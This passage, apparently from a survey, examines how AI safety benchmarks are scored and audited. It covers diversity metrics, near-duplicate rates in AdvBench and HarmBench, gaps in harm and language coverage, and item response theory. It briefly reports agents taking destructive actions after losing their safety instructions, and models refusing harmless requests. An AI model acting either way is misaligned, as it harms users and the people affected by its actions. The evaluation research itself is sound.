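Agrawal and colleagues took a more general approach, which turns any ordinary search metric M into an intent-aware one. The evaluator calculates M separately for each type, treating items on other types as irrelevant, and then takes the weighted average:

M-IA = Σ (over every type c) of w(c) × M(c).

In Agrawal and colleagues' two-category example, the five results that IA-Select chose had an ordinary nDCG of 0.7396 for the category with weight 0.7 and 0.6612 for the one with weight 0.3. The weighted average is 0.7161. This score is hard to judge because no single order can be ideal for both categories, so the maximum is below 1. Agrawal and colleagues know of no way to find the maximum except exhaustive search.

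Some intent-aware metrics work against diversity. Precision is the share of results that are relevant. Suite A's precision is 0.8 for fraud, 0.2 for self-harm and 0 for weapons, so with the unequal weights its intent-aware precision is 0.54. Suite B gets 0.36, and a suite of ten fraud prompts would get 0.60, the highest possible. With equal weights, every suite of ten gets one third. Average precision, which also considers the order of results, can favor repetition even when the weights are equal. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics* (Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz, 2018) gives such an example, in which the second result adds twice as much to the score by repeating the first result's subtopic as by covering a new one.

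ERR-IA, the intent-aware version of expected reciprocal rank, avoids this problem. Its formula is

ERR-IA = Σ (over every type c) of w(c) × Σ (over every place k) of (1 ÷ k) × V(k, c) × Π (over every earlier place j) of (1 − V(j, c)).

V(k, c) is the probability that item k satisfies type c, as in IA-Select. The product is the probability that no earlier item has satisfied it. The factor 1 ÷ k is the rank discount, so a searcher satisfied by the fourth result adds a quarter as much to the score as one satisfied by the first.

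For an unordered suite, the evaluator drops 1 ÷ k, and the rest simplifies to the quantity that IA-Select maximises. A suite chosen by IA-Select will therefore score well almost automatically, so a high score is weak evidence of good coverage unless someone else supplies the weights and labels for scoring.

If V equals α for every prompt, unordered ERR-IA equals α times the weighted score in the previous example, so suite A again gets 90% of the best possible score. The two metrics differ when prompts vary in quality. Suppose self-harm has three vague prompts with V = 0.1, and fraud has one excellent prompt with V = 0.9. The α formula with α = 0.5 uses only the number of prompts, so it multiplies the credit for a new self-harm prompt by 1/8 and for a new fraud prompt by 1/2. ERR-IA multiplies the self-harm credit by 0.73 and the fraud credit by 0.1. It gives far more credit to the new self-harm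 prompt, which is right if the ratings are sound.

### Which properties a safety suite needs

Amigó and colleagues proposed ten conditions that a diversity metric should meet and checked 19 existing metrics against them. Four concern the order of results, for example that the top of the list should get more weight, and matter only if a run of the suite may stop early. The table shows the other six, reworded for prompts.

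| Condition | Subtopic recall | Intent-aware precision | α-nDCG | ERR-IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt earns more if it tests more types | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new prompt earns more on a type with fewer prompts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new prompt earns more on a type with weaker prompts | No | No | No | Yes |
| After one good enough prompt, others on that type earn nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
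| Types with higher weights count for more | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding irrelevant prompts lowers the score | No | No, for a fixed number of results | No | No |

The second condition is essential for a safety suite because a metric that fails it may score suite A higher than suite B. The third matters if the builder has rated how well each prompt tests its harm type. Without such ratings, α-nDCG is good enough.

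The first and fourth conditions suit search better than safety testing. A prompt that combines fraud and weapons shouldn't earn full credit for both, because a refusal may concern only one of them. And no single prompt can measure a failure rate. An evaluator who uses ERR-IA should therefore keep V well below 1, even for excellent prompts.

The fifth condition concerns weights, which are useful but are also the reason for suite A's 90%. The standard α-nDCG fails this condition only because it has no weights, and they are simple to add, as Zhao and colleagues do.

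The last condition matters more for a test suite than the table suggests. If a model fails 20 of 100 prompts, and the builder adds 100 garbled prompts that never draw a harmful response, the failure rate falls from 20% to 10%. Subtopic recall, ERR-IA and the total behind α-nDCG would stay the same. Intent-aware precision would halve if the evaluator calculated it over the whole suite, as in the example above. The table lists this metric as failing the condition because Amigó and colleagues calculate it over a fixed number of top results, which items added at the end do not change. Their new metric, rank-biased utility, meets all ten conditions, partly by subtracting a fixed amount for every item. However, this can also penalise prompts that test rare harms. If the metric subtracts 0.001 per prompt, adding a prompt with V = 0.5 on a type of weight 0.001 lowers the total. It is safer to remove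 invalid prompts before calculating any score.

Using a metric that meets all ten conditions would not have revealed the gap in suite A, because none of the conditions requires a low score when a listed harm type is missing. If every position in the ranking has equal weight and there is no penalty for adding prompts, rank-biased utility is the same as unordered ERR-IA.

Amigó and colleagues also tested the metrics on 30 sets of results from the 2014 TREC web competition. They measured how well each metric detected improvements that all the other metrics agreed on, using a scale where a random metric scores 0. Rank-biased utility scored 0.802, ERR-IA 0.796 and subtopic recall for the first ten results 0.397. Plain DCG also scored 0.796 even though it ignores subtopics, so the test hardly measures sensitivity to diversity. Subtopic recall probably did badly because it changes only when a subtopic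 enters or leaves the list, which makes it more useful as a check published alongside an overall score than as the overall score itself.

### Reporting more than an average

*A Comparative Analysis of Cascade Measures for Novelty and Diversity* (Soboroff, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) studies the family of metrics that includes α-nDCG and ERR-IA, and recommends reporting a variety of measures. Recent search papers often do this. *Search for Coverage* (2026), for instance, gives α-nDCG and subtopic recall for the first ten results. A report on a safety suite needs a little more detail, as in this one on the two example suites.

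| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on fraud, self-harm, weapons | 8, 2, 0 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Subtopic recall | 2 of 3 types | 3 of 3 types |
| Types with at least three prompts | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Least-covered type | Weapons (0 prompts) | Self-harm and weapons (3 each) |
| Weighted score, α = 0.5 | 90% | 99% |

The counts are the most useful part, because readers can apply their own weights and thresholds to them. For a list of fifty types, the full table can go in an appendix, but the main report should name every type that has no prompts. The builder should remove near-duplicate prompts before counting, because none of these metrics compares prompts with each other.

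Combining the measures into one number can again hide a missing harm type. The D#-measures, which Wu and colleagues describe in their survey, average subtopic recall with a weighted relevance score. With equal weights, leaving out one of fifty types lowers recall's contribution to the score by only one percentage point. Wu and colleagues also describe Simpson's index, which ecologists use to measure biodiversity. It is the probability that two items drawn at random belong to the same type, so a lower score means more diversity. Suite B scores 0.27 and suite A scores 0.64. But a suite with eight, one and one prompts for the three types scores 0.62, almost the same as suite A, even though it tests weapons and suite A does not.

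The report should also state α, the weights, the threshold for counting a type as covered and whether the score is a share of the best possible score. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that benchmarks often use the same familiar metric names with different definitions, judges and ways of combining results. It recommends that every benchmark publish these details.

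Reporting the number of harm types that the judge can score is also useful. If the judge has no category for a type, like misinformation in the earlier comparison of judges, that type counts as covered by the prompts but not by the results. CoverageBench, the search benchmark from Samuel and colleagues, makes a similar distinction by separating the information in the retrieved documents from the information that reaches the final answer.

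### Incomplete lists and wrong labels

A suite can have full coverage of an incomplete list. Suppose the list in the example should have included privacy, which neither suite tests. Suite B's subtopic recall would then be 75% instead of 100%, and its equal-weight score would be 83% instead of 100%. Merging types can also inflate subtopic recall. If the builder of suite A combines self-harm and weapons into one type called "physical harm", subtopic recall rises from two thirds to 100% without any new prompts. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of how finely to divide subtopics is "inevitably vague and subjective".

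Clarke and colleagues had the same problem with search. Their theory assumes a complete list of the facts a searcher might want, possibly thousands or millions, but the lists for their test queries averaged 17. They argue that a document containing a listed fact probably contains related, unlisted ones, which is another reason to give repeats some credit. This argument applies only partly to harms. A second fraud prompt may test a kind of fraud missing from the list, but it is unlikely to reveal anything about weapons. The best a builder can do within the report is name the harms that the suite knowingly leaves out. Yu and colleagues included this among their criteria for assessing safety benchmarks.

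Wrong labels can distort scores even more, especially subtopic recall. If one of suite A's eight fraud prompts is mislabeled "weapons", the counts become seven, two and one. Subtopic recall rises from two thirds to 100%, and the equal-weight score from 65% to 83%, although the suite still doesn't test weapons. The opposite mistake, a missing label, makes a suite look worse than it is. Zhai and colleagues accepted such errors when they assumed that unjudged documents covered no subtopics.

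Automatic labels make both mistakes. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) calculates α-nDCG and subtopic recall from a language model's labels. Compared with human relevance judgements on 55 topics, the model's labels had 69% precision and 90% recall, so about three in ten of the documents it accepted were wrong, and it missed about one in ten of the relevant ones. The researchers considered this accurate enough to compare search systems but acknowledged it as a limitation. That accuracy would not be enough to show that a suite tests a rare harm.

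In the earlier example, a classifier labelled 109 prompts as weapons, but only nine of those labels were correct. If a builder picks ten of the 109 at random, there is about a 41% chance that none of them concerns weapons, yet the type would count as covered ten times over. One could allow for this by giving each type its own α, equal to the share of its labels that are correct. The unordered formula should then drop the division by α, which would inflate the score of badly labelled types. A type's credit becomes its weight times the probability that at least one of its prompts has the right label. For weapons that probability is 59%, so the type would earn 59% of its weight, which is more accurate than full credit. Having a person read the prompts, as suggested earlier, is still better than any correction.

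Even correct labels don't make two suites' coverage comparable, because suites can use the same name for different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell add that two suites can agree closely on models' overall rankings and still disagree within a category. If two suites both report full coverage of privacy, a reader still has to check the prompts to see whether "privacy" covers leaked medical records or a stranger's home address.

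## Repetition and gaps in existing safety benchmarks

Coverage scores count prompts, so near-copies can make a harm type look better tested than it is. Researchers can find near-copies in a published benchmark by comparing its prompts with one another, without running any model. They can also sort the prompts by harm type to find types with few or no prompts. These audits have found heavy repetition in one of the most cited safety benchmarks and large gaps across the field.

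### Near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests from 2023. Later benchmarks have drawn prompts from it and from HarmBench, so repetition in either can carry over into them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) count more than 5,700 papers that cite these two benchmarks or their main derivatives.

Golchin and Wetter measured the similarity of every pair of prompts within each benchmark. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a threshold, and as unique otherwise, using thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. There is no agreed threshold for "near-identical", so they ran the same check on samples of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, matched in size to each benchmark. They consider this a lenient comparison because maths problems don't need to be as varied as real attacks.

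At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-duplicate. Over 11% had an almost exact copy, at a threshold of 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems.

HarmBench had much less duplication than AdvBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of a maths sample of the same size. Golchin and Wetter suggest that a well-designed dataset should be about 85% unique. The maths sample reaches that level at a threshold of 0.8, HarmBench at 0.9, and AdvBench only at 0.99. AdvBench never reaches 90%.

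The comparison with maths problems may exaggerate how repetitive safety benchmarks are. Two maths problems can need the same arithmetic but differ in their stories, names and numbers. *SORRY-Bench* points out that AdvBench's prompts are all commands. Shared phrasing can raise the similarity between requests about different crimes. HarmBench is a better comparison because it also consists of harmful requests, but its duplicated share at 0.85 is 16%, compared with 89% for AdvBench. HarmBench is smaller, so each prompt has fewer chances to match another, but size explains little of the difference. The two maths samples differ in size in the same way, and their duplicated shares are only about three percentage points apart. AdvBench's repetition therefore seems to come mainly from how its creators wrote it, since HarmBench shows that harmful requests can be more varied.

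Golchin and Wetter argue that each group of duplicates tests a single harmful intent, so one response per group would be enough, and that the duplicates make models look safer than they are. Duplicates could also make a model look less safe than it is, if it answers the most repeated requests. Comparing the text of the prompts is not enough to tell which happens for a given model.

### How the threshold drives the counts

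Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the share of AdvBench prompts counted as duplicates from 45% to 89%. Benchmark builders use an even wider range of thresholds. SSP-Bench removes prompts above 0.95, while *SafetyFlow* (2025), which builds safety benchmarks automatically, treats anything above 0.75 as a duplicate. Two builders could therefore both report removing all duplicates while using very different thresholds.

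A low threshold can also link prompts that are not very similar. Suppose prompts P and R each have a similarity of 0.88 to Q, but only 0.78 to each other. At a threshold of 0.85, all three count as duplicated, and software that groups matching prompts may put P and R together because both match Q. If it keeps only one prompt from the group, it may discard a request that no remaining prompt closely resembles.

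A high similarity threshold misses requests that are repeated in different words. In the earlier phishing example, prompt D retold prompt A as a story, and their similarity was only 0.30, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch. The audit's figures are therefore counts of similar texts, and the number of repeated harmful requests could be higher or lower.

The measured share of redundant questions also depends on the counting rule. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, checked its own set of 200 biology and chemistry questions. It split each text into overlapping runs of eight characters, then scored each pair of texts by dividing the number of runs they share by the number that appear in either. At a threshold of 0.80, it found ten groups of similar questions, containing 48 questions in total. *FUSE* keeps one question from each group and counts the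 other 38 as redundant, which is 19% of the set. Golchin and Wetter's rule would count all 48, or 24%.

The number of distinct prompts in AdvBench depends on how its near-duplicates are grouped. About 234 of its 520 prompts have a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95. If they form 117 separate pairs, keeping one prompt from each pair leaves 403. If they all belong to one group, keeping one leaves 287. An audit should report the number of groups along with the share of duplicated prompts.

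Removing duplicates also changes the mix of a suite. All the redundant questions in the *FUSE* set came from one source, a collection of questions about laboratory protocols. That source supplied 66 of the 200 questions (33%), but only 28 of the 162 that remain after grouping (17%). The share of questions from a laboratory safety test rises from 42% to 52%, although nobody decided that laboratory safety deserved more weight. A builder who removes duplicates should check the balance between harm types again afterwards. (The duplicates also make the usual error bars too narrow, as a later section explains.)

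*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025), which studies general benchmarks, avoids thresholds by averaging similarity over the whole benchmark. This makes benchmarks easier to compare, but the average can hide exact copies. Suppose a suite of 520 prompts consists of 260 pairs of identical prompts, and prompts from different pairs have a similarity of 0.20. Each prompt has one exact copy and 518 other prompts with a similarity of 0.20, so its average similarity to the rest of the suite is (1 + 518 × 0.20) ÷ 519, or about 0.202. Without any copies the average would be 0.200, so the average barely changes even though half of the suite is redundant.

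The most informative report gives the share of duplicates at several thresholds, as Golchin and Wetter do, and includes a few example pairs from just above and just below each threshold. Readers can then judge whether the pairs test the same thing.

### Too much fraud and too little self-harm

A benchmark with no duplicates can still have most of its prompts cover only a few harms. The broadest check of this is the 2024 *SORRY-Bench* analysis, which sorted the prompts from ten older datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, into 44 categories. The older datasets had categorized harms differently. Some had a single category for illegal activities, while others separated tax fraud from drug use. Many had no category for legal advice or political campaigning.

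*SORRY-Bench* first merged these lists and split up the vaguest categories. GPT-4 then assigned each prompt to a category or to "Others". Four of the researchers read every prompt in "Others" and decided whether it needed a new category or a finer division of an existing one. They repeated the process until all four agreed the list needed no more changes. This is a practical way to find missing categories, but only for harms that at least one of the ten datasets had already tested.

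The over-represented categories included fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes. Self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud, and there were also few prompts about crimes involving animals. *SORRY-Bench* argues that failures in the neglected categories can be just as severe.

These counts have two weaknesses as a measure of imbalance. *SORRY-Bench* describes removing duplicates only later, when the team picked prompts for its own benchmark, so some of the surplus in categories such as fraud may be repeats. The comparison also assumes that each of the 44 categories should ideally have an equal share of prompts, but that share depends on how finely the team divided the categories. Almost any reasonable weighting would call for more self-harm prompts, while the need for more prompts about animal crimes is more debatable.

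Correcting the imbalance took a lot of new writing. Only 26 of the 440 prompts in the balanced benchmark (5.9%) are identical to ones in the older datasets.

### What the clustering of five benchmarks shows

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared benchmarks without using their category labels. They took prompts from AILuminate, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and a dataset from the company Gretel, and calculated that they needed 1,635 from each. They converted the prompts into embeddings, reduced these to two dimensions and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

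They chose six clusters and had GPT-4 name them from a few sample prompts. The names included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. A developer who tested a model only on Gretel's dataset would therefore learn little about how it responds to prompts about self-harm.

The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.470. To calculate this score for one prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. The score is

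(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b),

and the researchers average it over all prompts. A score of 1 means tight clusters that are far apart, 0 means that prompts lie on the border between clusters, and a negative score means that many are probably in the wrong one. A prompt with a = 0.53 and b = 1.00 scores 0.47, so a typical prompt is roughly half as far from its own cluster as from the next one. The groups are recognisable, but they overlap.

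Even this modest score probably overstates how distinct the clusters are, because Bennion and colleagues tried several embedding models, compression methods and settings, and looked for a high silhouette score. They also measured it after compressing the embeddings, which loses information and can distort distances. A second common method for choosing the number of clusters suggested five instead of six. The six clusters are therefore a convenient summary of the prompts, but weak evidence that harms fall naturally into six kinds.

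Prompt length is a further complication. The median prompt had between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but over 700 in Gretel's dataset and WildGuardMix, the two benchmarks that stand out for their subjects. Embeddings partly reflect length and style, so some of the apparent difference in harms may be a difference in format. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge this confound. Shortening the long prompts to their underlying requests and clustering again could test for it.

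Six clusters are also too few to reveal a missing rare harm. If a benchmark has hundreds of prompts about guns and none about biological weapons, the benchmark will still appear in the weapons cluster. Clustering is useful for a quick look at unlabelled prompts, but to check whether a particular harm is missing, a builder has to search for it by name.

### Comparison with ordinary chat traffic

Benchmarks can also differ from what people type. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity with embeddings and with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight.

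| Comparison | TF-IDF similarity | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. The figures of 0.18 and 0.19 seem low given the many near-identical pairs in AdvBench, presumably because they are averages over all pairs, most of which have little in common.

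Kaur concludes that AdvBench and HarmBench sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. The evidence that they are narrow is better than the evidence that they are redundant. On two other measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020), but they should be closer together if they largely repeated each other.

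A collection of harmful requests naturally also differs from ordinary conversation, most of which is harmless. But the comparison does show that a model's failure rate on these benchmarks can't be taken as its failure rate in everyday use. Suppose a model fails in every long role-play conversation and nowhere else, and these conversations make up 2% of its traffic and none of the suite. Its failure rate on the suite would be 0%, but it would still fail in one of every fifty conversations with users.

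A more important limit, which Kaur acknowledges, is that a benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still closely resemble attack traffic, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a proper check, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Gaps and reuse across the field

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. The datasets include training data and tests of bias and moral values, as well as tests of harmful requests. Of these datasets, 113 (78.5%) are only in English. One dataset covers 106 languages by machine translation, and the other 143 together cover 31.

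Few of the datasets contain natural conversations with a chatbot. About half are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 were built by filling in templates, which can produce large numbers of similar prompts. HolisticBias, for example, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make roughly 460,000 test cases. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consist entirely of text from language models. Röttger and colleagues worry that such methods miss the messiness of real use, including the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm.

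Newer datasets also reuse prompts from older ones more often. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 (57.6%) drew some or all of their prompts from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of 43 (23.3%) in 2023. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign of a maturing field. Reuse saves work and can make results easier to compare, but if a model does well on two benchmarks that share prompts, the second result adds less evidence than it seems to.

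Reuse can also let test prompts into training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked a safety training corpus for prompts from its planned benchmarks. It found 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, but 196 of 1,000 from BeaverTails, 185 of them exact matches. It removed the overlapping BeaverTails prompts before reporting results. These figures apply only to that corpus, but a builder who combines several public datasets could easily create the same problem.

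Röttger and colleagues also examined nine popular collections of benchmarks and found that none was comprehensive. The broadest, TrustLLM, covers malicious instructions, bias and moral values, but not knowledge of chemical weapons. Combining collections would fill some of these gaps but would increase overlap.

The review ends in 2024, but the preference for English has continued. *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, the 2026 catalogue, lists 165 of its 195 benchmarks (85%) as English-only. The two percentages come from different selections of datasets, so they don't show that the imbalance has grown. The catalogue also marks the code repositories of 137 benchmarks as stale, which suggests that many gaps will stay unfilled. It recommends that anyone who combines benchmarks to support a release decision audit the combination for language coverage and repeated kinds of failure. Benchmark creators could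 make such audits easier by listing what their benchmarks leave out, but only 72 (34%) of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed include this information.

### Gaps within a language

A benchmark's list of languages reveals little about which harms it covers in each one. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, treating each language within a dataset separately. The table shows the best material they found for each harm. "Original" means people wrote the texts in that language.

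| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Original | Original | Original |
| Harassment | Original | Original | Original |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Original |
| Extremism | None | Original, but partial | Translation |
| Sexual content | Translation | Culturally adapted translation | Original |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Original | Translation |

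The lack of any self-harm material in Hausa is the most serious gap. Onuoha and colleagues point out that people often talk about self-harm indirectly, in idioms that a translated prompt would miss. They also found that languages with more resources don't reliably have better coverage. Swahili, for example, has original misinformation data, prompted by an election, while French has none.

There is even less material for testing chatbots than the table suggests. The original Hausa and Swahili material in the table consists of labelled social media posts and similar passages, which are useful for training a hate speech detector but are not requests to a chatbot. One Hausa test set does contain prompts, but its paper describes 986 and the public release has 300.

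The same audit found extensive reuse. Four Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, but each labels them differently. One of them has 101,014 items, and counting these as new would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data. Several French benchmarks translate the same English prompts, so their results are less independent than they look. Checking for duplicates within each dataset would miss both problems.

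The audit covers only three languages, and only one person assigned the ratings for each language in a dataset, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

### Gaps in tests of AI agents

Agents are AI systems that use tools and take actions, such as sending email or running code. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 agent safety benchmarks by the risks they mainly test. Nine concentrate on risks from several agents interacting, seven on memory, and four on people deliberately using agents for harm. None mainly tests robustness, although seven touch on it. Robustness includes whether an agent behaves the same way when a user rewords a task.

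The counts can overstate how well the benchmarks cover a risk. In the terms of the previous section, memory would count as covered by seven benchmarks. Six of them are devoted to memory, and all six test outside attacks. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long conversation to save space, which can happen without an attacker. Li and colleagues report that this loss has already led to destructive actions in real use.

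The benchmarks are also weak on realism and severity. Only 5 of the 40 run agents in live or containerised systems, and only two explicitly weight failures by severity. One researcher made the initial coverage ratings. Three language models then checked them for mistakes and suggested few changes, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this check does not replace a second human rater.

*LatentRiskBench* (2026) sorted the cases in six agent benchmarks by what an observer must see to recognize the danger. In some cases a single output is enough. Others require seeing the proposed action or a sequence of steps, and the hardest depend on the state of the whole task. For example, sending a price list to a customer may be fine unless a manager withdrew approval three steps earlier. Only 73 of 4,636 cases (1.6%) were of this last kind, and 72 of those came from two benchmarks. The paper also introduces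 its own benchmark for such risks, which creates an incentive to stress the shortage, but the imbalance is so large that reclassifying some cases would hardly change the result.

### The audits side by side

The audits measure different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another.

| Audit | Benchmarks | Redundancy measure | Coverage measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golchin and Wetter | AdvBench | Prompts with a close match | None | Over 45% duplicated at 0.95; about 89% at 0.85 |
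| Golchin and Wetter | HarmBench | Prompts with a close match | None | 16% duplicated at 0.85 |
| *FUSE* | 200 biology and chemistry questions | Shared runs of characters | Number of questions per source | 38 redundant, all from one source |
| *SORRY-Bench* | Ten older datasets | Exact matches with the new benchmark | Prompts in each of 44 categories | About a third as many prompts on self-harm as on fraud |
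| Bennion and colleagues | Five safety benchmarks | None | Share of prompts in six clusters | Different emphases, overlapping clusters |
| Kaur | AdvBench and HarmBench | Similarity within the benchmarks | Similarity to ordinary chats | Over three times as similar to one another as to chats |
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 open datasets | Reuse of older datasets | Languages and purposes | 57.6% of 2024 datasets reuse data; 78.5% of all datasets are English-only |
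| Onuoha and colleagues | 20 datasets in three languages | Shared source texts | Six harms in each language | No self-harm material in Hausa |
| Li and colleagues | 40 agent benchmarks | None | Ten kinds of risk | No benchmark mainly on robustness |

None of these audits reports how many near-duplicates each harm type has. A suite builder needs that figure most, because fifty prompts on self-harm may amount to only five different requests. Anyone with a labelled benchmark could calculate it by running the duplicate check separately for each type. Comparing texts also doesn't show whether models respond to similar prompts in the same way, which a later section examines.

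### When repetition is useful

Some repetition is deliberate. A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, so a benchmark has to test several wordings. *SORRY-Bench* adds 20 altered versions of each of its 440 prompts, which makes 8,800 more. The versions include questions, slang, misspellings and translations. A duplicate filter with a low similarity threshold would delete many of them, although they are needed to test the effect of wording.

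The benefit depends on recording which prompts are wordings of the same request. Suppose a suite has ten requests in 20 wordings each, or 200 prompts. Model A responds harmfully to every wording of one request and refuses all the others. Model B responds harmfully to two wordings of each request. Both fail on 10% of prompts, but Model A's developer has one request to fix, while anyone who tries enough wordings can get Model B to help with all ten. The share of requests with at least one failure is 10% for Model A and 100% for Model B. An evaluator can calculate this share only if each prompt is labeled with its underlying request.

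A benchmark that repeats requests deliberately should also repeat each one equally often. *SORRY-Bench* gives every request the same number of versions, so each has the same weight in the average. AdvBench repeats some requests more than others, which unintentionally gives them more weight.

Translations can serve the same purpose. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested ten models on versions of the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages, on subjects such as caste, religion and health. The safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. That figure may sound worse than it is, because if agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, a model that gives its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language, independently, would do so in all 12 for only about 12% of prompts (0.84^12 = 0.123). Poor translations and mistakes by the judge would lower the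 figure further. Even so, a suite that kept only one language version of each prompt could not have revealed the inconsistency.

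## Redundancy measured from model responses and activations

Two prompts can share almost no words and still give the same information about models. The audits in the previous section compared texts, so they can't detect this repetition. Suppose a builder tests eight models on three prompts.

| Prompt | Models that respond harmfully |
|---|---|
| Request for a phishing email | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Request for a forged prescription | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
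| The phishing request, retold as a story | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

The results for the first two prompts have a correlation of 1, so either prompt is enough if the goal is only to rank these eight models. A filter for repeated results would therefore remove the forged prescription. The story makes the same request as the first prompt, so a filter for repeated requests would remove it, even though the results for those two prompts have a correlation of 0.

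*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, a June 2026 study of six safety benchmarks, includes a method that selects prompts using models' results on them. It defines the distance between two prompts as 1 minus the correlation between their results, picks the prompts that best represent the rest, and weights each by the number of prompts it represents. This closely resembles facility location with model responses in place of embeddings.

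When only a few models are tested, unrelated prompts can produce identical results by chance. If two unrelated prompts each cause four of eight models to fail, there are 70 possible sets of four, so the prompts have a 1 in 70 chance of matching. A suite of 400 such prompts has 79,800 pairs, and about 1,140 of them would match by chance. Builders therefore need results from many models and a statistical model of how prompts differ.

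### Item response theory

Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT) to compare people who have answered different exam questions. *Comparison of CTT and IRT*, a teaching module for test designers, explains that scores tied to particular questions are useless for such comparisons when some people had much easier questions than others.

Studies of safety benchmarks mostly use the two-parameter version. It gives the chance that a model passes a prompt as

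P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, which in a safety test means only its tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. Software estimates these numbers together from a table of which models passed which prompts.

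A prompt's information measures how much its result narrows down the estimate of a model's ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P).

It is highest when the model has an even chance of passing, because the result is then hardest for the evaluator to predict. The table shows three invented prompts.

| Prompt | a | b | Chance of passing at θ = −1 | Chance of passing at θ = 1 | Information at θ = 0 |
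|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Privacy | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 62% | 0.06 |
| Biological weapons | 2 | −3 | 98% | 99.97% | 0.01 |

The privacy prompt provides little information because safer models pass it only slightly more often than others. The weapons prompt has as high a discrimination as the fraud prompt, but it separates models with abilities around −3. An average model is almost certain to pass it, so it provides about a hundredth as much information about that model as the fraud prompt does.

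### What eight benchmarks have in common

In the largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete results, they then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain the eight abilities.

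One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks associated with them.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench; −0.67 to −0.77 between those two and OR-Bench-Hard |
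| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.89 means that abilities on HarmBench account for about 79% of the variance in abilities on SORRY-Bench (0.89² = 0.79). A developer who has run one benchmark learns little more about a model's overall rank by running the other. But the two may still give different results for particular harms, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks did.

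OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. The negative correlations mean that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so averaging the benchmarks cancels out part of what they measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 random prompts reproduced the ranking by the eight-benchmark average with a correlation of 0.65. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any of their methods for choosing prompts achieved. The reversed average is easier to estimate, but it isn't a better measure of safety because it rewards needless refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately.

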